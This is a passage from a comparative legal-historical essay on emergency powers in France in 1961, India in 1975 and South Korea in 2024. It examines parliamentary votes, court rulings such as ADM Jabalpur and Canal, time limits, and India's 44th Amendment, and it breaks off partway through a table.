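The Supreme Court also ruled on the declaration itself on 19 November, in the case of Yoon's prime minister, Han Duck-soo. It called martial law unconstitutional and illegal, according to News' *South Korea's top court overturns ex-Premier Han's 15-year prison sentence* (2026). But the judges voted nine to three to overturn Han's conviction for helping Yoon by arranging the cabinet meeting, because prosecutors had not proved his intent (KSL, *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*). They left in place findings about what he did after the declaration, and he remains in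 detention while the Seoul High Court reconsiders the case.

In the most recent final ruling on Yoon himself, the Supreme Court on 26 November upheld his acquittal in a case about his testimony under oath. According to UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*, he maintains that the decree was a lawful use of his powers, while prosecutors have asked the appeal court for the death penalty. That court is due to rule on 26 January 2027. Yoon is also appealing a 30-year sentence over military drone operations against North Korea in October 2024.

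The trials would have been unlikely if the vote had failed, since prosecutors seldom try a president who is still ruling by martial law. They therefore do not help explain why the vote succeeded, though they may make a future president more careful.

### Why the outcomes differed

Several differences between the three countries could explain the results.

| | France, 1961 | India, 1975 | South Korea, 2024 |
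|---|---|---|---|
| Formal power over the emergency | None | Approval within two months | Power to have it lifted at any time |
| Votes needed | For censure of the government only: a majority of all deputies | A majority of those voting in each house | A majority of all members |
| Who had the votes | The government had survived every censure motion | The government | The opposition |
| Access to the building | Open | Open, but some members were in jail | Soldiers and police tried to block it |
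| Members' protection from arrest | Not a factor in the dispute | Did not cover preventive detention | No arrest during a session without the Assembly's consent, unless caught in the act |

India had the strongest rule on paper, because its emergency would have lapsed if parliament had done nothing, whereas martial law in South Korea would have continued until the Assembly acted. Yet the Indian parliament approved its emergency, and the South Korean Assembly ended martial law. Requiring approval was clearly not enough when the government had enough votes in parliament.

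Control of the majority also differed between the two cases, so they do not show that a power to revoke is better than a requirement of approval. Gandhi would have won under the South Korean rule. Yoon would probably have lost a vote under the Indian rule, but he could have kept his powers for up to two months before holding one. But if his soldiers had sealed the parliament building, the Indian rule would have been the better protection, because martial law would eventually have lapsed without a vote.

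According to Sagar, India's constitution now lets one tenth of the Lok Sabha's members force a special sitting within 14 days, at which a simple majority can revoke the emergency. Under this rule, the 61 members who voted no in 1975 could have forced a sitting, but they would have lost the vote.

Even a hostile majority with the power to revoke may not be enough to check the executive, as Hindenburg's dissolution of the Reichstag in July 1930 showed. Yoon could not respond to the South Korean Assembly's vote by dissolving it, because the president has no such power. The Assembly had both the power to revoke and protection from dissolution, whereas the French parliament lacked the first and the Reichstag lacked the second. We cannot tell from a single successful case how much each contributed.

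The size of the majority required made no difference in India, where the government won 85 per cent of the votes cast and well over half of the whole House, which would also have met today's stricter test for approval. In South Korea, the 190 votes to end martial law were 39 more than necessary but 10 short of two thirds of the Assembly, so the vote would have failed that night if ending martial law had required as many votes as impeachment. This is a good reason to make an emergency easier to end than to begin, as the Basic Law does.

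The executive's control of the majority is the difference that best fits the outcomes in India and South Korea. That control depends partly on the system of government. An Indian prime minister normally needs a majority in the lower house to hold office, whereas South Koreans elect their president and Assembly separately, so different parties can control them. The three cases cannot show whether a president whose party controlled the Assembly would have met resistance, although the 18 members who broke with Yoon suggest that party loyalty has limits.

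France adds less to this comparison because the vote never took place, but it shows how a parliament can lose a right when the text is unclear and the only authority willing to interpret it relies on the executive's own letters. Article 77 left Yoon much less room for such an argument because it requires the president to comply.

Access and immunity are the hardest to assess. Because the blockade in Seoul failed, the case shows only what an opposition majority can do once it is in the chamber. In India, members' lack of protection from preventive detention did not change the result, but in a more evenly divided House, a government could have jailed enough opponents to win. South Korea's rule might have prevented this if soldiers had obeyed it, but it was not tested, because enough members reached the chamber before anyone arrested them.

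## Did courts check the executive?

Courts do not need a majority in parliament to rule against a government, so they might have restrained de Gaulle and Indira Gandhi when parliaments did not. French and Indian judges heard challenges to emergency measures, but they never ended an emergency and seldom changed what the executive did. Their most effective ruling saved several condemned men in France, but it came a year after de Gaulle had given up his powers under Article 16. Germany's Basic Law protects the Constitutional Court during a state of defence, but this protection is untested because Germany has never declared one. South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon only after the National Assembly had ended martial law.

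### An opinion within a day

The Constitutional Council was the first French body to give its view on the use of Article 16, though only in an advisory role. Under an ordinance of November 1958, it must meet immediately when the president consults it and publish a reasoned opinion on whether the conditions are met. De Gaulle wrote to it on 22 April 1961, and it replied the next day.

The Conseil constitutionnel's *Avis du 23 avril 1961* (1961) mostly describes the generals' revolt in Algeria. Its last part, which Chevallier prints in full, concludes that the revolt gravely threatened the institutions of the Republic and that the public authorities could not function "in a regular manner". Article 16 sets a stricter condition, that their regular functioning be "interrupted". Chevallier is almost certain that the Council widened the condition on purpose.

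The softer wording made little difference in April, because the revolt would also have met the stricter condition, at least in Algeria. It mattered in the summer, when it could still cover the terrorist attacks. The Council never had to say whether the conditions still existed, because nobody had the power to ask it until a reform in 2008.

Chevallier considers the Council's published opinion a particularly strong safeguard because no president could, politically or morally, ignore an unfavourable one. That may be true, but the Council was very unlikely to give an unfavourable opinion the only time it was asked. It had one day to decide while rebels held Algiers, and its members probably had little independent information about the army.

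The president must also consult the Council about his measures, but the Council did not publish these opinions. Chevallier regretted this, because the government was working almost normally from May onwards and published objections might have carried weight with the public. He suggested making publication automatic, which would not have required a constitutional amendment. He also wondered whether the Council's advice was why de Gaulle kept his measures so narrow. Researchers have since read the Council's deliberations in a 1962 case, so its archives may hold the answer.

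### No power to answer

On 14 September 1961, Chaban-Delmas asked the Council whether he could accept the censure motion. It replied the same day that it had no power to tell him.

The president of either house could refer a question to the Constitutional Council under three articles of the constitution, which covered disputes over whether members' bills and amendments went beyond the subjects open to legislation, the compatibility of treaties with the constitution, and ordinary laws awaiting promulgation. The Council also had to review organic laws (which fill in the details of the constitution) and the two houses' rules of procedure. The Council reasoned that a motion of censure fitted none of these categories and that nothing in Article 16 added another.

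This reading of the text is hard to fault. But declining to answer in practice favoured de Gaulle, because it left the decision to a Gaullist, who based it on de Gaulle's own letters.

A case the following year suggests that the text was only part of the explanation. In October 1962 de Gaulle held a referendum to have presidents elected directly, using a procedure that most lawyers thought unconstitutional. Association Henri Capitant reports that the Council's members agreed and approved a note to de Gaulle saying so, by seven votes to two with one abstention. But when the president of the Senate, Gaston Monnerville, asked the Council to review the law after voters had approved it, the members decided by six votes to four that they could review only laws passed by Parliament, a decision Monnerville described as the Council's suicide.

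*Le constitutionnalisme français partie 1* (Association Henri Capitant, 2022) argues from the French Constitutional Council's deliberations that most of its members did not see themselves as constitutional judges in the German or American sense. The four who did included two former presidents of the Republic, Vincent Auriol and René Coty. The constitution's text evidently left room for disagreement on this, at least in 1962.

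### Rubin de Servens: which measures could judges review?

The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, had much broader powers than the Council because it could annul unlawful acts of the executive. Petitioners led by Rubin de Servens asked it to annul de Gaulle's decision of 3 May 1961 creating the second of his military tribunals. It ruled on 2 March 1962, five months after the emergency ended.

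The judges classed the invocation itself as an "act of government", a category of decisions that French courts regard as too political to review, and said that they could assess neither its legality nor how long it lasted. They reasoned that the invocation allowed de Gaulle to legislate on subjects that Article 34 of the constitution reserves to Parliament and to issue regulations on all others, as the executive normally does. Article 34 covers criminal procedure and the creation of new kinds of courts, so the decision of 3 May was legislation, and an administrative court could not review it.

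Article 16 did not bar judges from reviewing the decision to invoke it. French judges created the doctrine of acts of government, and they still use it. In a 2024 judgment reproduced in Guillaumin's *La justiciabilité des actes de l'administration*, the European Court of Human Rights observed that French judges use the doctrine to limit their own jurisdiction and have never defined it precisely. In March 2025 another French court applied it to a ban on Israeli companies exhibiting certain weapons at a naval trade fair.

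Massot (2013), in *Le Conseil d'État face aux circonstances exceptionnelles*, a history by a former senior member of the court, adds a later case about an officer named d'Oriano. Under a decision of June 1961, the army could place soldiers on special leave "notwithstanding" any law or regulation to the contrary. In October 1964 the Conseil d'État held that this phrase did not expressly remove the officer's right to be heard, and that the circumstances of the time did not justify denying it to him. Together the two rulings produced this division:

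| Act under Article 16 | Example | Could the Conseil d'État review it? |
|---|---|---|
| The invocation and its duration | Decision of 23 April 1961 | No, it was an act of government |
| A general measure on a subject reserved to Parliament | Military tribunal created on 3 May 1961 | No, it counted as legislation |
| A general measure on any other subject | No example in either case | Yes, by implication |
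| A decision about one person | Special leave for d'Oriano | Yes |

The division follows from the way the constitution separates laws from regulations, but it gave the gravest measures the most protection from review. De Gaulle could not have created a criminal court by ordinary decree, so when he created one under Article 16, the measure counted as legislation and courts could not review it. The Constitutional Council did not review such measures either, because its members gave only confidential advice on them. Judges also could not control how long de Gaulle kept his powers, so they could not check his clearest abuse, which was keeping them all summer.

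### Canal: the day before the executions

Seven months later the same court struck down a different special court. In April 1962 French voters had approved the Évian accords, which ended the Algerian war. The referendum law also authorised the president to take "all legislative or regulatory measures" needed to apply the government's 19 March declarations on Algeria. On 1 June de Gaulle used this power to create a Military Court of Justice. Nine days earlier, the High Military Tribunal, which he had set up in 1961, had spared General Salan's life.

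The new court condemned several members of the OAS, a terrorist organisation fighting to keep Algeria French. André Canal and two other prisoners in Paris challenged the ordinance that had created the court. The Conseil d'État ruled on 19 October. According to Massot, the authorities had scheduled the executions for the day after the judges sat.

The ministers of justice and the armed forces argued that the court could not hear the case. The ordinance, like the decision of 3 May 1961, created a criminal court, and the ministers would have won if the judges had treated the two alike. But the Conseil d'État held that the referendum law had only allowed the president to use his ordinary power to make regulations on subjects that normally required a law, without giving him legislative power. His ordinance was therefore still an administrative act that the judges could annul.

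The judges held that the president could set up a special court but could restrict the essential rights of the defence only as far as was indispensable, in the circumstances of the time, to apply the declarations of 19 March. The new court's procedure departed seriously from the general principles of criminal law, and defendants had no appeal of any kind. The judges found no evidence that applying the declarations required these restrictions and annulled the ordinance.

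The ruling was bold, because the referendum law mentioned "legislative" measures and the judges could have read the word literally. But the court already reviewed ordinances that governments issued under powers delegated by Parliament, until Parliament ratified them, and it extended that practice to powers delegated by the voters.

De Gaulle was furious. The ruling came nine days before his referendum on presidential elections, and the Conseil d'État had advised that the referendum was unconstitutional. He also seems to have believed that the court had not raised the same objections when the government consulted it about the ordinance. Massot, citing a colleague's research, reports that the court's advisers had raised those objections but thought it was not their place to question whether such a serious crisis made the measure advisable.

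De Gaulle later wrote that this "abusive body" needed reform. The decrees of July 1963 did the court little harm. They required closer contact between its advisory and judicial sections and created a commission that ended up helping to enforce its judgments.

Parliament did more to undo the ruling. In January 1963 it ratified the ordinance, putting the Military Court of Justice beyond the reach of the Conseil d'État, and set up a permanent State Security Court. The government introduced another bill the next month. On 19 February, after a joint committee of the two houses had failed to agree, the prime minister asked deputies for a new reading (Assemblée nationale, 1963). The resulting law let the Military Court of Justice finish trying the men who had ambushed de Gaulle's car at Petit-Clamart in August 1962. The court condemned their leader, Jean Bastien-Thiry, to death, and a firing squad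 shot him on 11 March 1963.

In France, judicial review saved the condemned men who were still awaiting execution in October 1962. It did not stop the government from using the court that had sentenced them to condemn others, but ministers first had to win votes in Parliament.

### India: closing one door

India's government amended the constitution before judges could rule on the emergency proclamation. The 38th Amendment, which took effect on 1 August 1975, made the president's satisfaction that a grave emergency existed "final and conclusive". According to Bhatt, it barred courts from reviewing proclamations of national emergency, financial emergency and central rule over a state, as well as ordinances issued by the president and state governors.

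The amendment also protected laws and official actions from challenge under the fundamental rights that the president had suspended. But this covered only actions that the state would otherwise have been competent to take. Detainees began to argue in the High Courts, the highest courts in the states, that an official who detained someone without following MISA, the preventive detention law, was not competent to do so.

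At least eight of India's High Courts, including those of Delhi, Bombay and Allahabad, held that they could still hear habeas corpus petitions despite the president's order of 27 June 1975. The High Courts of Andhra Pradesh, Kerala and Madras held that they could not. Some petitions had an effect even without a judgment. For example, the government freed the journalist Kuldip Nayar shortly before the Delhi High Court was due to rule on his detention.

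In November 1975 India's Supreme Court struck down the part of the 39th Amendment that declared Indira Gandhi's election valid, on the ground that Parliament could not destroy the constitution's basic structure. But she kept her seat, because the judges accepted Parliament's retrospective changes to election law. Those changes had removed the basis for the Allahabad High Court's judgment against her, which the Supreme Court set aside.

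Days later, Chief Justice A. N. Ray convened 13 judges to reconsider the basic structure doctrine. Nobody had requested this; Ray suggested that Tamil Nadu had, but its lawyer said the state stood by the earlier judgment. On the third day Ray announced that he was dissolving the bench and walked out.

### ADM Jabalpur

The government appealed against the High Courts' rulings on detention, and the Supreme Court heard the appeals together as *ADM Jabalpur v. Shivkant Shukla*. "ADM" stands for additional district magistrate, an official with the power to order detentions. On 28 April 1976 the court ruled for the government by four votes to one. Ray and Justices M. H. Beg, Y. V. Chandrachud and P. N. Bhagwati wrote separately, but their argument had the same main steps:

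1. Article 359 allowed the president to suspend the right to go to any court to enforce the fundamental rights he named. His order of June 1975 named Article 21, which protects life and personal liberty.
2. Article 21 was the only source of a right to personal liberty against the state. Any older right had merged into it when the constitution came into force.
3. Article 21 says that the state may take away a person's liberty only "according to procedure established by law". A detainee who complained that officials had broken MISA was therefore relying on Article 21, whatever he called his claim.
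4. A petition for habeas corpus was thus an attempt to enforce a suspended right.
5. No detainee could bring one while the order was in force, even if an official had ignored the statute or acted out of malice.

The first step was sound because it matched the text of Article 359. The third and fourth depended heavily on the second, which Justice H. R. Khanna disputed. He held that the right to life and liberty did not come from the constitution, and that even if Article 21 had never been written, the rule of law would bar the state from imprisoning or killing a person without legal authority.

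Khanna accepted that the president's order stopped detainees from relying on Article 21. But MISA was an act of parliament that limited what officials could do, and the order had not repealed those limits. A detainee who said an official had broken the act was asking the court to enforce it. The High Courts could hear such a case because Article 226 lets them issue writs to enforce fundamental rights and "for any other purpose".

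At the hearing, Khanna had asked the attorney general, Niren De, whether there would be any remedy if a policeman killed someone out of personal enmity. De conceded that, on his argument, there would be none while the emergency lasted.

Khanna had the better argument. Parliament amended MISA during the emergency to let officials withhold the grounds for detention, which would have been largely unnecessary if no detainee could go to court anyway. During the emergency of the 1960s, the Supreme Court had also allowed detainees to plead malice or a breach of the statute. The majority distinguished that case because the earlier presidential order had covered only people held under particular defence laws, whereas the 1975 order had no such condition. The wording did differ, but that did not show that the president could free officials from an act of parliament by suspending a constitutional right.

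The High Courts' review had begun to check the executive, at least in a few cases, but the Supreme Court's judgment ended that review and left detainees unable to challenge their detention in court for the remaining eleven months of the emergency.

### Khanna's career and the overruling

Ray retired in January 1977. Khanna was next in seniority and by custom would have succeeded him, but the government appointed Beg instead, and Khanna resigned. After Gandhi lost the election in March, the new government offered to make Khanna chief justice and ask Beg to step down. Khanna refused because he thought it improper. According to Bhatt, the new prime minister also asked him for proposals to prevent a repeat of the emergency, and some of them went into the 44th Amendment, which left the majority's ruling with little practical effect.

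The Supreme Court did not overrule *ADM Jabalpur* until 24 August 2017, in *Puttaswamy*, a nine-judge case on the right to privacy. In the leading opinion, Justice D. Y. Chandrachud, whose father was one of the majority judges in 1976, called all four majority judgments "seriously flawed". He adopted Khanna's view that life and liberty exist independently of the constitution. The overruling mattered as a statement of principle, but it came 40 years after the Emergency ended, too late to help anyone detained under MISA.

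### Why did judges defer?

The simplest explanation for the courts' restraint is that the law left them no choice. This fits the Constitutional Council best, because in September 1961 it had a short list of powers and none of them applied. It fits the Conseil d'État less well, since its judges had themselves created the rule that stopped them from reviewing the invocation, and in *Canal* they were able to avoid calling the measure "legislative". It fits *ADM Jabalpur* least, because the proclamation shielded by the 38th Amendment was not at issue, and eight High Courts had read the suspension of rights differently from the Supreme Court.

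The government's power over judges' careers may be a more plausible explanation. In 1973 Gandhi's government had made Ray chief justice over three more senior judges, all of whom had just ruled against it on the basic structure doctrine. In 1976 it transferred 16 High Court judges. One had heard Nayar's case in Delhi, and the government sent his colleague on that case back to a lower court. Any judge could see that ruling against the government might harm their career.

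But judges did not always do what the people who promoted them wanted. V. R. Krishna Iyer owed his place on the Supreme Court partly to Gandhi's law minister, yet he refused her the unconditional stay she wanted in June 1975. Ray, Beg and Chandrachud all sat on the bench that ruled partly against her that November. The majority's later careers should not be treated as a reward either. All four served as chief justice, but Ray already held the post, and the government that replaced Gandhi's promoted Chandrachud. Of the four, Gandhi's government promoted only Beg out of turn after the ruling.

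In France the president appointed three of the Council's nine ordinary members, and the presidents of the two houses appointed three each. Chevallier thought this left the executive too little influence to control the Council, though in 1961 the president of the Assembly was also a Gaullist.

Judges may also fear that a government will ignore them or retaliate against their court. The Conseil d'État applied the Vichy regime's anti-Jewish laws, and Massot thinks it did so partly because it was unwilling to risk its survival by opposing them. He suspects that regret over this may have influenced some of the judges in *Canal*, who faced a much smaller risk. De Gaulle hated their ruling, but he did not have the condemned men executed.

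Fear is harder to establish as the judges' motive in India. The government appealed against the High Courts' rulings instead of openly defying them, so the Supreme Court had little reason to expect disobedience. Bhagwati said in 2011 that the judgment had been wrong and that his colleagues had talked him out of his initial view. His admission came 35 years later and may flatter him, but it at least suggests that pressure among the judges mattered as well as pressure from ministers.

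Finally, judges often lack the facts to tell whether an army is loyal or a plot exists, and section 16A of MISA allowed the government to hide its reasons for a detention. Missing facts are a good explanation for the Council's caution on 23 April 1961, but not for *ADM Jabalpur*, because a judge can check whether the right official signed an order or whether the police are holding the right person without secret intelligence. In *Canal*, the judges could find most of what they needed in the ordinance.

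### Invocations and single measures

Some lawyers think courts should not review decisions to invoke emergency powers, even when they can. Chevallier argues that the decision belongs to the French president because the constitution makes him its guardian. Krishna Iyer took a similar position in 1974, when a detainee argued that the emergency India proclaimed during the 1971 war should have ended. He treated this as a political question for voters.

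There is a practical case for this view. A court that wrongly strikes down an emergency may deprive a government of powers it needs in the middle of a revolt, while a court that upholds one in haste gives it a legal endorsement that is hard to withdraw. The Council's opinion of April 1961, for example, could still be used to justify the emergency months after the facts had changed. But the argument assumes that someone else can end an unjustified emergency. In France Parliament had no such power, and in India the voters did not get the chance until 1977.

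Even if judges should not review a decision to invoke emergency powers, they could still review what is done under them, such as a detention or a newspaper ban. French judges had reviewed such measures long before 1961. In 1919 the Conseil d'État reviewed wartime restrictions on two women working as prostitutes in Toulon, and upheld them in light of the time, the place and the danger that the authorities wanted to prevent. In June 1960, during the Algerian war, it condemned the seizure of newspapers by prefects, the government's local representatives. The prefects had claimed to be investigating crimes against the state, but no prosecutions followed, and the court concluded that they had wanted only to keep the papers from readers.

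Reviewing an emergency measure can overlap with judging the emergency itself. The judges in *Canal* had to consider the circumstances of the time to decide whether the special court was indispensable, and a government can always reply that they underestimated the danger. But they did not have to decide whether there was an emergency at all. The review Khanna supported in his dissent was narrower still, because a court could check whether an official had obeyed MISA without weighing the crisis.

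His rule would still have given detainees only modest protection. Judges would have had to consider almost 35,000 MISA detentions one by one, and the authorities could have withheld the grounds in four out of five cases. The High Courts could have freed people whom officials had detained carelessly or without authority, but a prisoner whose detention papers were in order would probably have stayed in jail until the emergency ended.

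## Did time limits end the emergencies?

Neither the French nor the Indian emergency had a fixed end date. De Gaulle alone decided when to give up his Article 16 powers. Article 352 gave India's parliament two months to approve a new proclamation but set no other deadline, so once parliament had approved Gandhi's in July 1975, the emergency could continue until her government chose to revoke it. India did not add regular renewal votes until 1978, and France did not add a review by the Constitutional Council until 2008.

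Chevallier thinks that de Gaulle could not have named an end date when he invoked Article 16, because the return to normal is a question of fact that nobody can settle in advance. That is true of the return to normal, but a lapse date only fixes the day on which somebody must decide again, so it does not have to predict the end of a crisis. De Gaulle did set dates for some of his own measures, as his decisions of June and September 1961 show.

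### How long they lasted

India made three proclamations under Article 352, and the two earlier ones also belong in the comparison. The days below are counted from each invocation to its revocation.

| Emergency | Stated cause | How long the cause lasted | In force | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1961 | Putsch in Algiers | 4 days | 23 April to 29 September 1961 | 159 |
| India, 1962 | War with China | 32 days | 26 October 1962 to 10 January 1968 | 1,902 |
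| India, 1971 | War with Pakistan | 13 days | 3 December 1971 to March 1977 | About 1,940 |
| India, 1975 | "Internal disturbance" | No clear end | 25 June 1975 to 21 March 1977 | 635 |

Rosenfeld dates the crisis caused by the generals' revolt to 22–26 April. De Gaulle's emergency lasted 159 days, about forty times as long, and all but three of those days came after the generals had given up. Gandhi's emergency lasted four times as long as de Gaulle's. Nobody can say when the "internal disturbance" she cited ended, though the police had jailed the leaders of the protests by the first morning.

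### Why de Gaulle stopped in September

The French cabinet announced on 20 September 1961 that de Gaulle would give up his powers at the end of the month. N.Z. Press Association's *De Gaulle Will Give Up Special Powers* reports that the cabinet gave two reasons in its communiqué: order had returned to Algeria and mainland France, and the trials of the ringleaders would be over by the end of September. De Gaulle also expressed satisfaction that parliament and the other public authorities had been able to function normally throughout the five months. He presumably meant this as a defence of his conduct, but he came close to admitting that the second condition of Article 16, the interruption of those authorities, had not been met for most of that time.

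Neither reason explains the date. Someone had tried to kill de Gaulle less than two weeks before the announcement, and the OAS was still very active. N.Z. Press Association's *New Negotiations With Algerian Rebels Likely* reports that 14 bombs exploded in the Algiers area within five hours on the evening of his 2 October broadcast. Almost every shop and café in central Algiers closed for half an hour that day because the OAS had called a strike. If terrorism had justified keeping Article 16 over the summer, as Chevallier suggests it might have, it still justified it in October. The trials did not require Article 16 either, since de Gaulle arranged for the special courts to continue without it.

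In the broadcast, de Gaulle said only that the alarm seemed to have faded "at present" and that he had therefore decided to stop using the powers. He added that they remained the supreme guarantee of the country and the state. Chevallier complains that this does not explain why de Gaulle stopped on 30 September, the day the decision was published, rather than a month earlier or later.

Politics is a better explanation. The cabinet made its announcement the day after Chaban-Delmas's ruling, which implied that deputies could try again to censure the government once the autumn session opened on 3 October. De Gaulle may already have decided before the ruling, but he had good reason to act before the session began.

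De Gaulle's opponents thought he was giving way to the public. Tribune socialiste's *Déclaration du Bureau National* (1961), a statement by the leadership of the small left-wing party behind the paper, claimed that he had implicitly recognised growing popular hostility to his regime, and that politicians who had supported him were changing sides. An opposition party had an interest in saying so, but the government's behaviour gives the claim some support, because it raised the price of milk when it announced the end of the emergency. Farmers had blocked roads and railways for a month that summer, and their union had just promised further action.

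If the opening of parliament's session did influence de Gaulle, a fixed date helped to end the emergency. Parliament regained its ordinary powers on that date, and the president could not move it because the constitution had set it long before the putsch.

### What outlived Article 16

On the day he ended the emergency, de Gaulle signed a separate decision that kept much of it in place. Unless parliament legislated otherwise, the decision extended the statutory state of emergency, the wider powers of internment, the power to ban subversive writings and the special rules for criminal investigations until 15 July 1962. It kept the two special military courts until a date to be fixed by law. It did not mention the fifteen-day police custody.

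The new expiry date was 289 days away, so de Gaulle's internment powers were due to last much longer after Article 16 than they had under it.

Of these extensions, Chevallier accepts the one for the special courts, because a court set up to try the rebels has no power left once it has finished their cases, and because keeping the courts was better than keeping Article 16 in force for their sake. He considers the extension of the state of emergency a technical mistake, since an ordinary statute already provided for one. He condemns the other three. Internment, bans on publications and special criminal procedure removed normal protections from citizens, and only parliament could do that once the constitution was working again. In his view, it did not matter that parliament would probably have agreed.

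His objection to the three is sound, but he was too generous about the courts. If a measure continues until a law ends it, the executive gets its way when parliament does nothing. De Gaulle was not bound by this rule in any case. When the High Military Tribunal spared General Salan's life in May 1962, de Gaulle abolished the tribunal himself.

Chevallier finished his article in November 1961, before it was known that the state of emergency would continue past 15 July 1962. According to Press' *Emergency To End In France* (1963), presidential decrees had extended it twice by the time it was due to end, at midnight on 31 May 1963. It had then been in force for 769 days. De Gaulle had used Article 16 to avoid the first vote on extending it, and parliament seems never to have voted on an extension.

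Some of the special procedure became permanent. In January 1963 the Assemblée nationale debated a clause in the bill on the State Security Court that would apply automatically whenever the government declared a state of emergency, even in only part of the country. In certain cases where the police had caught a suspect in the act, prosecutors anywhere in France could then take the case directly to the court on the justice minister's orders, based only on the preliminary police inquiry.

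### A parliament that postponed its own end

Article 352 set no end date for India's emergency, but the constitution gave the Lok Sabha that supported it, elected in March 1971, a five-year term. During an emergency, parliament could extend that term by law for up to one year at a time, and for no more than six months after the emergency ended.

Parliament used this power in February 1976, when the term had a few weeks left, and again that November. The first law moved the end of the term to March 1977 and the second to March 1978, so the Congress majority, elected for five years, had extended its term to seven. The 42nd Amendment, passed in the same period, also lengthened the normal term from five years to six.

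Indian members of Parliament who feared losing an election had a reason to prolong the emergency, because they could vote themselves another year in office as long as it lasted. Germany's extension of the Bundestag's term would give its members a similar reason.

On 18 January 1977 Gandhi unexpectedly announced a general election for March, although the Lok Sabha could have sat for another 14 months. The government relaxed censorship and released many opposition leaders, but the emergency remained in force throughout the campaign. Several opposition parties quickly joined forces as the Janata Party, which won 295 seats to 154 for Congress. Gandhi lost Rae Bareli to Raj Narain, whose petition had led to the Allahabad judgment.

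Indira Gandhi's outgoing government ended India's emergency on 21 March 1977, before she resigned, by advising the acting president to revoke the proclamation. She could have tried to use her remaining powers to stay in office, but there is no good evidence that she did.

### Why did Gandhi call the election?

The evidence for Indira Gandhi's motives in calling the 1977 election comes largely from her actions and the recollections of people around her. The most common explanation is that she expected to win. According to a much-repeated story, the Intelligence Bureau, the domestic intelligence agency, forecast a comfortable Congress victory. This explanation fits her decisions to give opponents who were just leaving prison about two months to organise, and to let her son Sanjay stand for parliament for the first time, in the constituency next to hers. Both lost. On this account, censorship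 and arrests had misled the government itself, because nobody was free to report how much people in northern India hated the sterilisation campaign.

Others believe that Indira Gandhi called the election to recover her democratic reputation. She was the daughter of Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, and criticism from abroad is said to have hurt her. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto had also announced elections in Pakistan eleven days earlier, which made India look bad by comparison. In her broadcast she spoke of reaffirming the power of the people, but this is weak evidence of her motive because any prime minister would say the same. As late as November 1976 she had also backed the second extension of the Lok Sabha's term. Her departure from office after losing is better evidence, though it shows only that she accepted the result, not why she had risked an election.

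Another theory is that Gandhi may have seen an election as a way to regain control from Sanjay, whose influence over the government had grown greatly. He appears to have opposed the election. The journalist Kuldip Nayar reported that Sanjay later told him he had wanted no elections for decades. If that is accurate, Gandhi overruled the person closest to her. But she let him stand for parliament, which does not suggest that she wanted to reduce his role.

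Finally, Gandhi may have wanted to hold the election before the economy got worse. Prices had fallen in the first year of the emergency but were rising again by late 1976. This would explain why she chose early 1977 over 1978, but only if she already thought she had to face the voters eventually.

These motives are compatible, and the expectation of victory is the best supported. Even if Gandhi wanted legitimacy, she is unlikely to have called an election she expected to lose. The legal deadline seems to have mattered least, since parliament had moved it to 1978 only ten weeks before she announced the election. At most, having to seek a new extension every year may have reminded her that she could not postpone an election forever.

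The 1977 election ended India's emergency only because Congress lost. India had also held a general election in February 1967, while the 1962 proclamation was still in force, but Congress won and that emergency continued for almost another year.

### The wars that ended and the emergencies that did not

The war with China ended in November 1962, when China declared a ceasefire. India's government could reasonably have kept the emergency for some months in case the fighting resumed, and in 1965 a war with Pakistan gave it a new reason. That war was over by the end of September, and the two countries signed a peace agreement in January 1966, but the emergency remained in force for two more years.

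The 1971 war with Pakistan lasted less than two weeks and ended in a decisive Indian victory. India fought no later war that would explain why the emergency continued. When Gandhi asked the president for a new proclamation in June 1975, the old one had been in force for 1,300 days. Both then stayed in force until March 1977. Between October 1962 and March 1977, India was under at least one emergency for almost three quarters of the time.

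Governments had practical reasons to keep these proclamations in force. Parliament had passed a Defence of India Act in each war, and each act depended on the emergency, so revoking the proclamation would have ended the government's powers under the act. Ministers could keep the proclamation in force without asking parliament again.

The Supreme Court left the length of an emergency to the government. In *Makhan Singh*, people detained during the 1962 emergency argued that a long emergency could leave citizens without their rights for years. Justice P. B. Gajendragadkar replied that the executive must decide how long it should last, because only the executive knew what the situation required. He added that the real safeguard against abuse was "enlightened, vigilant and vocal public opinion". Sagar objects that the court never asked how the public could stay informed when the emergency itself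 suspended freedom of speech, or whether the government could use detention to silence critics. The events of 1975 to 1977 support his objection, since public opinion restrained Gandhi's government only after she allowed an election.

### Does a lapse date help if the same people can renew it?

When there was an end date, the people it was meant to limit usually postponed it. In June 1961 de Gaulle gave himself a three-month power to remove police officers from the service, and on 8 September, when it ran out, he extended it to the end of the year. The French state of emergency was also extended past its July 1962 end date, and the Lok Sabha postponed its own deadline twice.

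If Article 352 had required a vote every six months in 1975, the votes would have fallen in about January 1976, July 1976 and January 1977. Gandhi would almost certainly have won all three, for the same reasons that she won in July 1975.

Indira Gandhi's majority was evidently less loyal than its votes suggested. Jagjivan Ram, the minister who had closed the debate on the emergency for the government in 1975, left Congress on 2 February 1977 and joined the opposition's campaign. But he did so only after she had called an election and it had become much safer to oppose her. He would probably not have broken with her over a renewal vote held a year earlier in a censored parliament.

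A lapse date would have been more useful against the 1971 proclamation than against the 1975 one. By 1974 ministers would have found it hard to explain to the Lok Sabha why a war won in December 1971 still required emergency powers. The government might have won the vote anyway, but it would have had to invent a reason, and it might well have decided that the powers were not worth the trouble. Time limits work best when an emergency continues because nobody bothers to end it. Gandhi's government badly wanted to keep the 1975 emergency, so its majority would have voted to renew it.

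A limit that nobody can extend avoids this problem. Laws passed by Germany's Joint Committee, for example, lapse at the latest six months after a state of defence ends, but this doesn't limit the emergency itself. A fixed limit on the emergency would be risky because a war could outlast it, and a government still under attack would then have to give up powers it needs or break the constitution.

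## Did the later reforms work, or did governments turn to ordinary law?

India rewrote Article 352 in 1978 and France amended Article 16 in 2008. Neither country has used its clause since, so the new rules are as untested as Germany's. We can still ask what difference the changes would have made in 1975 and 1961, and which powers governments have used instead.

### India's 44th Amendment

Shanti Bhushan, who had represented Raj Narain in the Allahabad case, became law minister in the government that replaced Gandhi's. On 7 August 1978 he presented the amendment to the lower house and gave his reasons for each change (Lok Sabha 1978). In a statement reprinted in Parliament of India's *The Constitution (Forty-Fourth Amendment)* (1978), the government argued that a proclamation of emergency had "virtually the effect of amending the Constitution" and should therefore need the same majority as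 an amendment.

| | Rule in 1975 | Rule since the amendment | Failure it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | War, external aggression or internal disturbance | War, external aggression or armed rebellion | Gandhi used the clause against protests |
| Advice | Article 352 did not mention the cabinet | The president needs the cabinet's decision in writing | The president signed before ministers had met |
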